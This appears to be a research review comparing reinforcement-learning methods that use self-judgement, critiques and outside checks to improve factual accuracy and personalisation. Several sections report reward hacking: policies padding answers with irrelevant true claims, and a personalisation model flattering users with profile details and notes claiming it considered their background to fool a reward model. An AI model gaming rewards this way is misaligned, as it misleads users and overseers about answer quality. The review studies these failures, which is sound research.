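In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge and give it only the question and the answer. For reasoning tasks, the judge marks the answer as correct or incorrect, and the reward is 1 or 0. For summaries, it gives a grade from 1 to 10.

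Most of the experiments used FLAN-T5-Large, an older Google model with 780 million parameters. Training on its own verdicts raised its average accuracy on 12 reasoning tasks from 31.23% to 37.09%, a little under half of the gain from training with the true answers, which raised it to 43.9%. Taking a majority vote among 40 answers from the untrained model gave 35.5%. The trained model needs much less computation because it generates only one answer per question, but it is only about 1.6 percentage points more accurate than the vote.

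Some of the individual gains are also less impressive than they look. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no logic puzzles, self-judgement raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.9%, about what guessing would give. Using true answers as the training signal raised it to 72.2%. On the task that depends most on factual knowledge, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, self-judgement raised accuracy from 53.2% to 53.5%, while true answers raised it to 68.8%.

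Pang and colleagues attribute the method's success to judging being easier than writing. In their main test of this, the model had to write a sentence using a given set of words. Human raters accepted 27% of its sentences, and the model judged them correctly 42% of the time. These figures aren't comparable, because tossing a coin would be right half the time, and rejecting every sentence would be right 73% of the time. The largest model they tested, with 11 billion parameters, wrote acceptable sentences 60% of the time and judged them correctly 66% of the time, slightly better than the 60% it would have scored by accepting every sentence.

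### A checklist prepared in advance

Li and colleagues' method falls between these two, because it looks facts up only before training. The starting model writes eight answers to each question, and a checker compares their claims with a copy of Wikipedia. The important supported claims become a checklist, which averages 11 items for the 14-billion-parameter model. A small truthfulness model is also trained on the supported and refuted claims to score a claim without looking anything up.

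During training, the reward combines the share of checklist items an answer matches (coverage), the share it gets right among those it addresses (accuracy), and the average truthfulness score of all its claims. Suppose a biography matches six of ten items, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims average 0.8 for truthfulness. Coverage is 0.6 and accuracy is 6/7, or 0.86. With the best weights the researchers found (a quarter, a quarter and a half), the factual part of the reward is 0.76. The full reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

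The claims used in these rewards come from the starting model's own knowledge, but Li and colleagues use Wikipedia to determine which of them count as facts. Their description of the rewards as derived entirely from the model's own knowledge is therefore only partly accurate.

They tested several rewards on Qwen2.5-14B. LongFact is a set of questions that call for answers of several paragraphs. Detail here means the number of supported claims divided by 64, capped at 1.

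| Training signal | FActScore | Detail on LongFact | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8% | 0.61 | – |
| Self-evaluation with P(True) | 52.0% | 0.23 | 8.6% |
| FActScore | 54.8% | 0.63 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.73 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 0.63 | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 0.78 | 94.6% |

The method in the P(True) row applies Self-Alignment for Factuality. Its answers were slightly more accurate than those of the full checklist method on two of the other measures, but they contained far less information. Using the truthfulness model alone gave the highest FActScore, though GPT-4.1 usually preferred the starting model's answers.

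The preference figures of about 95% overstate the checklist's advantage, because the comparison was with a raw model that had no training as an assistant. In a second comparison, which started from a model already trained on worked reasoning, the full method won 79.3% of the time. A simpler reward, FActScore plus a bonus for the number of claims, won 70.3% and came close to the full method on most accuracy measures. Much of the checklist's advantage therefore seems to come simply from rewarding detail.

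### Why accuracy alone is a poor reward

Rewarding a model for the share of its claims that are correct favours short, safe answers, a weakness FActScore shares. If the reward also includes a bonus for detail, the model can earn it by adding many true statements about something else. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked who Leon Wildes was, replied that he was an immigration attorney, and then listed facts about immigration law.

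Their reward has terms for accuracy, detail and relevance:

$$r = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number of those claims that search results support. $B$ is 1 if the answer is better than one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The method computes $F$ and $T$ with a faster version of VeriScore, a program that uses a language model, here Llama-3.3-70B, to extract claims and check them against Google results. The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, judges which answer is better, so the method still relies on self-judgement for relevance.

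The table shows averages over six sets of questions.

| Terms in the reward | Correct claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
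| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The accuracy term didn't shorten the answers here, probably because of the 1 in its denominator. A single correct claim scores 0.5, while nine correct claims out of nine score 0.9, so the term already rewards some detail. The answers became less relevant instead. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with accuracy and relevance as their main model, so their best-known results don't use the detail term.

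Padding an answer can still raise its reward, even with the relevance term. Suppose six of an answer's ten claims are correct, which gives an accuracy term of 6/11, or 0.55. Adding ten true but irrelevant claims would raise it to 16/21, or 0.76. That gain is about twice the 0.1 bonus for the better answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which reruns several published methods under common conditions, found this problem in a reward of the same design. The reward rose with the number of irrelevant claims, and for every method that produced long answers, about two-fifths of those answers contained such claims. Two other rewards it examined favoured brevity or correct formatting over the accuracy that the tests measure.

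*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compared rewards on the same models and also found the opposite problem. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from DeepSeek only for factual accuracy raised its accuracy from 24% to 47%. But the model made 14.8 claims per answer instead of 21.0, and its coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 23% to 14%. Training only for coverage raised coverage to 32% but lowered accuracy to 10%.

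### An all-or-nothing reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the share of correct claims with a single verdict. Qwen3-32B checks the whole answer against passages from web pages collected before training. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. Saying "I don't know" also gets a reward of 1.

They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and several alternatives. The all-or-nothing reward reduced the proportion of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, which they calculate as a relative reduction of 39.3%. A VeriScore reward reduced it to 40.6%, and DPO on VeriScore rankings reduced it to 53.4%. A reward for general quality, graded by a language model, raised it to 65.4%. In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell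 only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the model mostly learned when to decline. Wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8% as it began answering "I don't know" to more than half the questions. When the researchers made it guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, almost the same as the 20.2% before training, so it had evidently learned few new facts from the search results.

The two search-based rewards differed more in their side effects. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of general chat answers, the score fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore but only to 53.9 with the all-or-nothing reward. Maths and programming scores changed little with either reward.

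One reason is that irrelevant facts cannot raise a reward that is already 1, and each extra claim risks losing it. The judge also checks for contradictions instead of support, so a true but obscure detail isn't penalised just because the search found no support for it. And since all acceptable answers earn the same reward, the penalty for drifting from the starting model favours answers in that model's usual style.

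That penalty is essential because answers with more claims are less likely to earn the reward. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being correct, an answer with two claims earns the reward 90% of the time, one with ten claims 60%, and one with thirty claims 21%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model produced very short, uninformative answers. They also found that converting VeriScore into a pass or fail still harmed chat quality, so a pass-or-fail reward isn't enough on its own.

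Their comparison has two weaknesses. They describe no relevance term in their VeriScore reward, although such a term restored answer quality for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They also stopped training if any general skill fell by more than 10%, and this rule itself helped to protect those skills.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) and *SEVA* (2026) point out that an all-or-nothing reward can leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, because every answer in a group may score 0. If an answer needs thirty correct claims and each claim is 90% likely to be correct, only 4% of answers earn the reward, and about 71% of groups of eight contain no rewarded answer. *What Broke & Why* recommends partial credit for such cases, but only where the checker can be trusted.

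### When reasoning training adds errors

Developers train reasoning models mainly on maths and programming, with rewards for the final answer. Li and Ng (2025) found in *The Hallucination Dilemma* that this can make models less truthful. DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 45.2% for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built from it. When the models had to choose the correct answer from two options, V3 scored 70.6% and R1 scored 51.8%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found the same pattern in long answers, where R1's rate of false claims was 10 percentage points higher than V3's.

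The effect isn't universal, since OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's tests of truthfulness. The largest declines are also hard to interpret. One small model trained on R1's reasoning chose correctly between two options only 11.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many of its responses probably contained no valid choice.

Li and Ng propose three causes. First, when correct answers are rare, most updates are zero and a few are very large, which makes training unstable. Second, the model has to keep its output varied to find those rare answers, which raises the risk of invented claims. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so training doesn't push it towards the right one. The third cause explains why old errors survive, but not why training would add new ones.

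Their fix, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation, checks the reasoning as well as the answer. A small checking model compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages supplied with the question, and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. The method adds the average score to the reward for a correct final answer. It then reverses the sign of the GRPO advantage wherever it conflicts with a sentence's score. Training therefore makes supported sentences more likely and contradicted ones less likely, whether or not the final answer is correct.

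Training with the method on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4% and its score on a school maths test from 65.2% to 89.5%. Ordinary GRPO on the same data is the fairer baseline. On both plotted tests, one of maths and one of factual judgement, the method scored higher than GRPO throughout training.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) shows that rising accuracy can hide a model's declining reliance on the evidence it retrieves. This happened when a medical system was rewarded only for correct answers. Replacing the evidence with irrelevant text lowered this version's accuracy by 5 points, compared with 17 for a version also rewarded for faithfulness to the evidence.

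### Which comparisons are fair

| Method | Source of the verdict | Cost of judging | Gain | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Policy, reading Wikipedia passages | Several calls to the policy per answer; no separate judge | FActScore 0.639 to 0.686 (Llama-3.1-8B) | Fewer biographies attempted |
| Pang and colleagues | Frozen copy of the starting model, with no outside information | One short verdict per answer | Reasoning accuracy 31.2% to 37.1% (FLAN-T5-Large) | Average on five other tasks up 1.6 points |
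| Li and colleagues | Checklist and truthfulness model, both based on Wikipedia checks | 2 seconds per answer, after 20 hours of preparation | FActScore 46.8% to 61.2% (Qwen2.5-14B) | More detail; less accurate than with the truthfulness model alone |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 70B model with Google results; starting model for relevance | Under 5 seconds per answer, using 32 high-end GPUs | Correct claims 45.0% to 68.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 23% more supported claims; can reward padding |
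| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 32B model with stored web pages | One reading per answer; 2–4 times the throughput of VeriScore | False claims 61.9% to 37.5% (Qwen3-8B) | Shorter answers; declines more questions |
| Li and Ng | Small checker with supplied Wikipedia passages | One check per reasoning sentence | TruthfulQA 38.2% to 58.4% (Qwen2.5-7B) | Maths also improved, but was part of the training |

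The gains in different rows can't be ranked, because the models, questions and graders differ. Even the two FActScore results come from different versions of the test. Comparisons within a study are more reliable. For example, Chen, Asai and colleagues tried different rewards on one model, and Wen and colleagues changed only the judge. Li and colleagues' test of P(True) is the most direct comparison here between self-evaluation and search for long factual answers, but they designed one of the competing methods.

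*BEARING* (2026) compares self-evaluation with an outside check more cleanly, though its task is working out who is speaking in a meeting. It used the same policy, data and training algorithm for both rewards. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 59.9% with self-evaluation, and to 64.5% with a reward based on the measured direction of the sound. Self-evaluation was also less dependable, with results between 54% and 65% over three runs, although it did better than the sound-based reward in one of them. Within a few training steps, the model rated almost all its answers correct. In a separate check of the two rewards, self-evaluation had an AUROC of 0.57 for recognising correct answers, compared with 0.79 for the sound-based reward.

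## Experiments that use critique and self-judgement to personalise answers

Suppose a music journalist writing about Manchester's clubs asks which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk. The journalist's earlier questions to the model show a preference for exact dates and sources, and also mention a record collection and a bicycle. The model replies that Oasis played their first concert there, and a judge that has read the earlier questions scores the reply 0.4 out of 1.

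A single score gives an optimiser little information, because a reply could get the same score whether it lacks a date, lacks a source or sounds too formal. GRPO would teach the model to cite a source only if some of the sampled replies happened to cite one and scored higher for it. A written critique can point out that a source is missing, and the model can then add it in a single revision.

### Repeating the profile to gain reward

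The policy can also raise its score without helping the journalist, which researchers call reward hacking. It might write, "As a music journalist who collects records and cycles to work, you'll enjoy knowing that Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk." The reply still gives no date or source, but a judge may take the personal details as a sign that it fits the user.

In *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with an ordinary reward model, a separate network that gives each answer one number. In their example, a robotics manager asks for restaurants near an exhibition in Shanghai. The trained Qwen model addresses her by name, mentions her Tesla, compares a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors, and ends with a note that the response "fully takes into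 account the user's professional background". Notes like this raised the reward considerably but hardly improved the answers.

The reward model had seemed sound beforehand, scoring 78.7% on a benchmark of personalised judging, the same as GPT-4.1. A fixed set of answers presumably contains few such notes, because a policy learns to write them only by training against the judge. The reward model has a systematic bias, like the checker in Egashira and colleagues' experiment that accepted any answer containing "Certainly".

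### Training on written critiques

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering* (Salemi and Zamani, 2026; first released in August 2025) trained a policy on answers revised in response to critiques. It used LaMP-QA, which has about 24,000 training questions on the arts, lifestyle, and society. Each question comes with the user's earlier questions, a narrative in which the user explains what they want to know, and a rubric, which is a short list of points from the narrative that a good answer should cover. For example, a journalist might explain in the narrative that their article needs the date of the concert, the line-up and a source to cite.

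Each round of training runs as follows:

1. A search program picks the ten most relevant of the user's earlier questions.
2. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, reads them and drafts an answer.
3. A feedback model, which starts out as another copy of Qwen2.5-7B, reads the same material, the draft and the narrative. It writes 16 different critiques.
4. The policy revises the draft 16 times, once for each critique.
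5. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scores each revision from 0 to 2 on every point in the rubric. A program halves these scores and averages them.
6. The feedback model trains on the critique that led to the highest-scoring revision.
7. The updated feedback model writes one new critique of each draft, and the policy revises the draft accordingly. The policy then trains to write the revised answer straight away, without seeing the draft, the critique or the narrative.

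For the journalist, steps 4 and 5 might produce these scores:

| Version of the answer | Date | Line-up | Source | Average after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, which gives only the year | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Revised after "Add the month, the line-up and a source" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Revised after "Mention the record collection" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |

The feedback model would train on the critique in the second row. Mentioning the record collection doesn't raise the score because the rubric doesn't include it, so the usual way of gaming a personalisation score doesn't work.

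The program compares the 16 revisions only with each other, so the best one may still be worse than the draft. In step 7, the policy trains on every revision without any check that it improves on the draft. In one of Salemi and Zamani's examples, a user asks how to tell when turkey stock is ready, and the critique recommends adding cooking times for different bones. The revised answer then states that turkey bones need longer than beef bones, but gives 6 to 8 hours for turkey and up to 12 for beef. The draft did not contain this contradiction, and a rubric that lists what to cover might not penalise it.

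After three rounds, Salemi and Zamani compared the policy with several alternatives that used the same 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are average rubric scores, where 1 would mean every answer fully covered every point.

| Method | Arts and entertainment | Average of three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 0.313 | 0.416 |
| Earlier questions added to the prompt | 0.340 | 0.428 |
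| Training with a single score | 0.358 | 0.442 |
| Planning the answer before writing it | 0.352 | 0.453 |
| Training with written critiques | 0.345 | 0.469 |

Training with written critiques gave the best average, about 6% above training with a single score. In arts and entertainment, which would include the Boardwalk question, the single score did better. Adding earlier questions from a random other user to the prompt lowered the average to 0.347, so the model uses the profile even when it belongs to someone else.

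In the single-score version, the policy wrote 16 answers to each question and trained on the one with the highest rubric score. This is a reasonable baseline, but some of the critique method's advantage over it may come from extra information rather than the form of the feedback. The feedback model reads the narrative that the rubric comes from, so its critiques can describe what the user wanted, while the single-score policy never receives that information in words.

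Two annotators also compared 100 of the critique-trained policy's answers with those of the planning method, using the rubrics and narratives as a guide. They preferred the critique-trained policy in 44% of cases and the planning method in 23%, rated the rest as ties, and agreed closely with each other. Their judgements are useful support for the main test result, because Qwen2.5-32B had both selected the training critiques and graded that test. But the annotators hadn't asked the questions themselves, and they didn't compare written critiques with the single score.

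When Salemi and Zamani froze the feedback model instead of training it, the policy improved less in every subject. In a one-round comparison, training with a 7-billion-parameter feedback model produced a better policy than training with 3-billion or 1.5-billion versions. The gains levelled off in the third round. Salemi and Zamani also tried DPO, with the revision as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one, but it was generally no better than imitating the revision. They suggest that later drafts are already so close to their revisions that DPO forces an artificial contrast between them.

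### A critic that also gives scores

Zhu, Tao and colleagues call their own method Critique-Post-Edit. It keeps numerical rewards but takes them from a critic that first writes down what is wrong. The critic is a separate 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It learned from about 22,000 examples in which GPT-4o-mini had criticised and scored an answer, given a question and a user profile. It scores helpfulness ($h$), personalisation ($p$) and naturalness ($n$) from −5 to 5, and the reward is

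$$r = 0.35h + 0.40p + 0.25n$$

Suppose the critic scores the reply about records and cycling at 2 for helpfulness, −3 for personalisation and −2 for naturalness, which gives a reward of −1.0. The critique recommends dropping the personal remarks and adding a date and a source. If the revised reply scores 3, 3 and 2, its reward is 2.75.

During training, the policy writes four answers to each question and revises each one after reading the critique. The critic scores the revisions too. The training batch contains all four original answers and two randomly chosen revisions. The policy wrote the revisions with a critique in its prompt, but it won't have one when it answers real users. The update therefore weights each revision by how likely the current policy is to write it without the critique, divided by how likely it was with the critique. A cap on this ratio keeps a few unusual revisions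 from dominating the update.

The baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, with the ordinary reward model. For each of 300 test questions with user profiles, a judge model compared the trained model's answer with one from GPT-4o. The figures are how often the judge preferred the trained model's answer, after a statistical correction for length.

| Policy | Before training | Ordinary PPO | Critique-Post-Edit |
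|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 53.1% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.0% | 65.2% | 76.8% |

Both sizes scored about 11 points higher than with ordinary PPO, and the larger model also beat GPT-4.1, which scored 62.5%. Both models also improved on two other benchmarks. The method changes both the source of the reward and the answers in the training batch, so a further experiment on the 7B model separated the effects of the two changes, using six answers per question in every case.

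| Source of the reward | Revised answers in training | Preferred to GPT-4o | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | No | 51.8% | 995 tokens |
| Critic | No | 59.5% | 409 tokens |
| Critic | Yes | 64.1% | 447 tokens |

Replacing the reward model accounts for 7.7 of the 12.3 points gained, and training on revisions accounts for the other 4.6. The 4.6 is probably too high, because it comes from the best of five proportions of revisions that Zhu, Tao and colleagues tried. The other four scored between 61.4% and 62.5%, two or three points above training without revisions. With 300 test questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

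Much of the critic's resistance to reward hacking may come from rules that people wrote for it. Its prompt deducts three points for loading an answer with irrelevant profile details, two for remarking that the answer reflects the user's background, and one for addressing the user by their full name. It also penalises unnecessary length beyond 400 tokens. The ordinary reward model learned from overall quality ratings, and Zhu, Tao and colleagues don't describe giving it any such list. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of writing a critique before scoring from the effect of listing known tricks. A policy could still find a trick that isn't on the list.

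Keeping only the best revisions made training worse. When the program selected the revisions with the highest rewards, the policy scored between 54.7% and 59.4%, no better than with no revisions. Scores were even lower when it selected the revisions with the largest improvements. Zhu, Tao and colleagues suggest that the policy also needs poor revisions as examples of what to avoid. Salemi and Zamani's policy imitates every revision, so it has no such examples.

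In a check of the evaluation, GPT-4.1, the main judge, agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports the win rates, but the experts were assessing answers for users described in a profile, not for themselves.

### A teacher that has read the user's own text

*MIRROR* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses something the user wrote instead of a critique or a score. The tasks are also different, because the model writes research abstracts, news headlines and paper titles on the user's behalf. The data include the version that the real author wrote. In the running example, the journalist would ask the model to draft a sentence about the concert for the article, and the training data would contain the sentence that the journalist eventually published.

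*MIRROR* runs the same model under two prompts, once as a student and once as a teacher. The student's prompt contains the journalist's earlier writing and the task, which is all the model will have in normal use. The teacher's prompt adds the published sentence and an instruction to understand it and then write its own version. The student writes a draft, and at every token the program compares the probabilities that student and teacher give to each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which the program treats as fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead train the model to reproduce the published sentence word for word.

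Suppose the student has written "Oasis played their first concert at the Boardwalk". It gives a full stop a probability of 0.7 and the word "in", which would lead to a date, 0.3. The teacher has read a published sentence with a date in it, and gives the full stop 0.2 and "in" 0.8. The program measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w T(w)\log\frac{T(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w S(w)\log\frac{S(w)}{M(w)}$$

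where $T(w)$ and $S(w)$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token $w$, and $M(w)$ is their average. Here $D$ is about 0.13. It would be 0 if the two agreed and 0.69 if they had no possible tokens in common. Unlike a score for the whole sentence, this signal shows at which token the student should have continued, and how.

A variant called MIRROR-F adds some direct imitation of informative words, such as names and numbers, that appear in both the user's text and the student's prompt.

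Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, repeating each run three times. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared their outputs with the users' own texts for content and style. The table gives its combined scores out of 10.

| Model and task | Untrained, without the user's history | Ordinary fine-tuning | MIRROR | MIRROR-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, abstracts | 7.52 | 6.81 | 7.52 | 7.62 |
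| 1.7B, headlines | 2.64 | 2.77 | 2.57 | 2.92 |
| 1.7B, paper titles | 5.77 | 6.27 | 6.44 | 6.63 |
| 4B, abstracts | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.75 | 7.83 |
| 4B, headlines | 3.27 | 2.88 | 3.02 | 3.13 |
| 4B, paper titles | 6.57 | 6.35 | 6.37 | 6.57 |

*MIRROR* beat ordinary fine-tuning in five of the six comparisons and lost less performance on kinds of writing that were not in the training data. But it clearly beat the untrained model, which had no information about the user, only once and scored below it three times. MIRROR-F did better against the untrained model, with four wins, one practical tie and one loss. Both versions beat the untrained model on word overlap with the user's text in every case, so some of what they learned may be the user's typical wording. All these tests were automatic, and people contributed only the texts.

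The teacher's advantage could also cause errors. It can give "August 1991" a high probability because the date is in its input, but the student may not have learned the date. Training the student to match the teacher could teach it to supply a date even when it hasn't learned the right one. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* proposed a similar explanation for the errors that followed training on Wikipedia. Lai and colleagues don't test for this. In one of their examples, the task is to write an abstract for a study of written directions for blind people. They criticise a rival method for inventing 11 participants and credit *MIRROR* with avoiding unsupported detail. But the abstract written with *MIRROR* describes an analysis of "user interactions", which aren't in the task or the real abstract.

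### Judging each token while writing

*Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's own judgement without any training. The model runs under two prompts that describe different preferences. For the journalist, these might be brevity in one prompt and dates and sources in the other. The model drafts a few tokens under the first prompt, then calculates how likely it would have been to write each of them under the second, and accepts or rejects them in order. The prompts then swap roles for the next few tokens.

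If the drafting prompt gives a token probability $q$ and the judging prompt gives it probability $p$, the chance of acceptance is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

After a rejection, the program picks a replacement from the tokens that the judging prompt favours more than the drafting prompt does.

The rule comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by letting a small one draft its text. There, the rule guarantees that the draft doesn't affect the probabilities of the final text. In the previous example, the prompt for brevity gives a full stop a probability of 0.7 and "in" 0.3, while the prompt for dates and sources gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The model drafts "in" 30% of the time and always accepts it. It drafts a full stop 70% of the time but accepts only two in seven of those, or 20% of all drafts. In the remaining 50% of cases, it rejects the full stop and writes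 "in" instead. The final text therefore has "in" 80% of the time and a full stop 20% of the time, as if the model had used only the prompt for dates and sources.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove this in general, but the proof undermines their description of the method as one preference checking another. If the roles stay fixed, the drafting preference has no influence on the text. If they alternate, each short run of tokens follows one preference or the other, and no token has to satisfy both. (The experiments picked tokens somewhat differently from the proof, so they may not match it exactly.)

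The measured gains are hard to interpret. On Llama-3-8B, the average of four scores for helpfulness and harmlessness rose from 0.87 to 0.93 with four tokens drafted at a time, the best of six settings. The other five gave between 0.82 and 0.89, and two were worse than the unmodified model. According to the proof, this setting should affect only the speed and how often the roles swap, so the spread across settings suggests that chance could explain a gain of 0.06.

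A second test gave stronger results. GPT-4 compared answers produced with *Persona-judge* to answers produced with an ordinary prompt containing the same preferences, using nine models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. It chose the *Persona-judge* answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions, when results were averaged over nine qualities such as humour, vividness and professionalism. Perhaps a model follows a few preferences at a time more closely than a long list. On correctness, GPT-4 favoured the ordinary prompt for three of the nine models on one set of questions and for two on the other.

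These preferences are general qualities that many users might want, and the tests used no individual user profiles or human raters. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so the improvement doesn't last. Zhang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the model already recognises the preferences in its prompt.

### A simulated user and an external judge

The methods so far start from a description of the user or of the preferences to satisfy. In *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025), the policy, Qwen2.5-3B, starts without one and has to infer the user's profile during the conversation. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a fixed profile and reveals it gradually. After each message, the policy writes a reply and its current estimate of the profile, and other systems supply all the rewards.

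The first part of the reward measures how well the estimate matches the true profile:

$$r_{\text{profile}} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct entries}}{\text{entries in the estimate} + \text{entries in the true profile}}$$

Suppose the simulated journalist's profile has five entries, including the job, the record collection and the bicycle. If the policy lists four entries and three are correct, the first part of its reward is 6/9, or 0.67. Wrong guesses and omissions both lower this score. For the second part, GPT-4o-mini judges the reply, giving it 1 if it is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 if it fails on any of these.

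The policy gets no reward in the first part for repeating the profile in its reply, because it writes its estimate separately. The judge's prompt also includes a warning against replies that merely repeat or flatter. But the judge has to decide whether the user would want to go on chatting. In one of the prompt's examples, a detailed explanation of why a soufflé failed scores 0 because it reads too much like an article, though the music journalist might well prefer that sort of answer.

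Training used 3,821 profiles. The test used 74 new profiles of the same kind and another 74 with unfamiliar categories of information. GPT-4o scored every reply over ten turns using criteria similar to those in training, so the test partly measures how well the policy learned to meet those criteria. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the same 3-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Familiar kinds of profile | Unfamiliar kinds of profile |
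|---|---|---|
| No special prompt or training | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| Self-critique prompt | 52.4 | 7.3 |
| Imitating example replies | 44.3 | 24.4 |
| DPO | 45.3 | 27.3 |
| Simulated user and external judge | 73.4 | 52.7 |

Of the results in these five studies, the self-critique row comes closest to testing unaided self-critique. The model writes a reply, criticises it in two sentences for ignoring what the user has revealed, and rewrites it, with no change to its weights. On familiar profiles, this gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training with outside rewards, and beat both imitation and DPO. On unfamiliar profiles, it gave only about a tenth. The weakness may be due more to the small model than to self-critique, since GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt scored 75.8 and 51.2, about level with the trained policy. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on its own critiques, so the table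 can't show how well that would work.

Removing one reward at a time showed that the judge's reward contributed more than the profile-match reward. The policy scored 66.2 on familiar profiles with only the judge's reward and 45.5 with only the profile reward. Evidently, a model can learn to describe a user accurately without learning to tailor its answers to them. The full version also adapted well when the simulated user's preferences changed halfway through a conversation. Its score dipped to 70.3 at the change and reached 82.4 three turns later, while the DPO version's score fell from 71.6 to 25.7 and recovered little.

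Zhao and colleagues had people rate several models that could simulate the user, and also used these people's judgements to compare models that could act as the judge. GPT-4o agreed most closely with the human judgements, but the team used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for training. All conversations in the main test were with simulated users.

### Who judges whom

| Method | Who writes | Who critiques | Who scores | Outside check | Part played by people |
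|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salemi and Zamani | Qwen2.5-7B | A second copy, trained separately | Qwen2.5-32B | Users' narratives and the rubrics drawn from them | Two annotators compared 100 pairs of answers |
| Zhu, Tao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B or 14B | A separate 14B critic, taught by GPT-4o-mini | The same critic | None during reinforcement learning | Three experts helped check the test judge |
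| Lai and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B or 4B | Nobody | The same model after reading the user's text, through its token probabilities | The user's own text | Authors supplied the texts |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | One model under two prompts | Nobody | The same model under the other prompt | None | None |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Nobody | GPT-4o-mini for replies, a program for profiles | The simulated user's known profile | Raters helped choose the simulator and judge |

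Only *Persona-judge* uses self-judgement in the strict sense, meaning that a model assesses its own output without outside help, and it doesn't train the model. *MIRROR* trains a model on signals from the same weights, but the teacher has read what the user actually wrote, which works much like an answer key. In Salemi and Zamani's method, the critic and the policy are identical at the start of the first round, so the first critiques are self-critiques. Even then, the critic has the user's narrative, and a larger model uses a rubric to decide which critiques to keep. Critique-Post-Edit and the simulated-user method both use separate judges.

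None of the five experiments therefore tests the personalisation equivalent of plain P(True), in which a model rates how well its own answers suit a user and trains only on those ratings. The closest results come from methods that use better information than a deployed model would have, such as the user's explanation of what they wanted or the text they later wrote. A company could collect this information from willing users, but a model answering the journalist for the first time would not have it.

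Annotators and experts also stood in for users, judging whether an answer suited a person described in writing, and some tests used simulated users. None of the experiments had users rate answers to their own questions.

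## Tests of judging for a particular user, and of what personalising does to accuracy

A model that trains on its own ratings of how well an answer suits a music journalist will improve only if those ratings resemble the journalist's. To test this, researchers need a record of the journalist's preferences. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, distinguish two ways to get one. In first-person evaluation, the journalist chooses between two replies. In third-person evaluation, someone else reads a description of the journalist and chooses for them. A model could match every third-person label and still misjudge what the journalist prefers, because the person who supplied the labels was also guessing.

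### Predicting what real people chose

Dong and colleagues gave models a description of a person, a question and two responses, and asked which response the person would prefer. They compared the verdicts with what the people had reported about themselves. GPT-4 was the best of four judges, averaging 72.5% agreement over four datasets, where guessing would give 50%.

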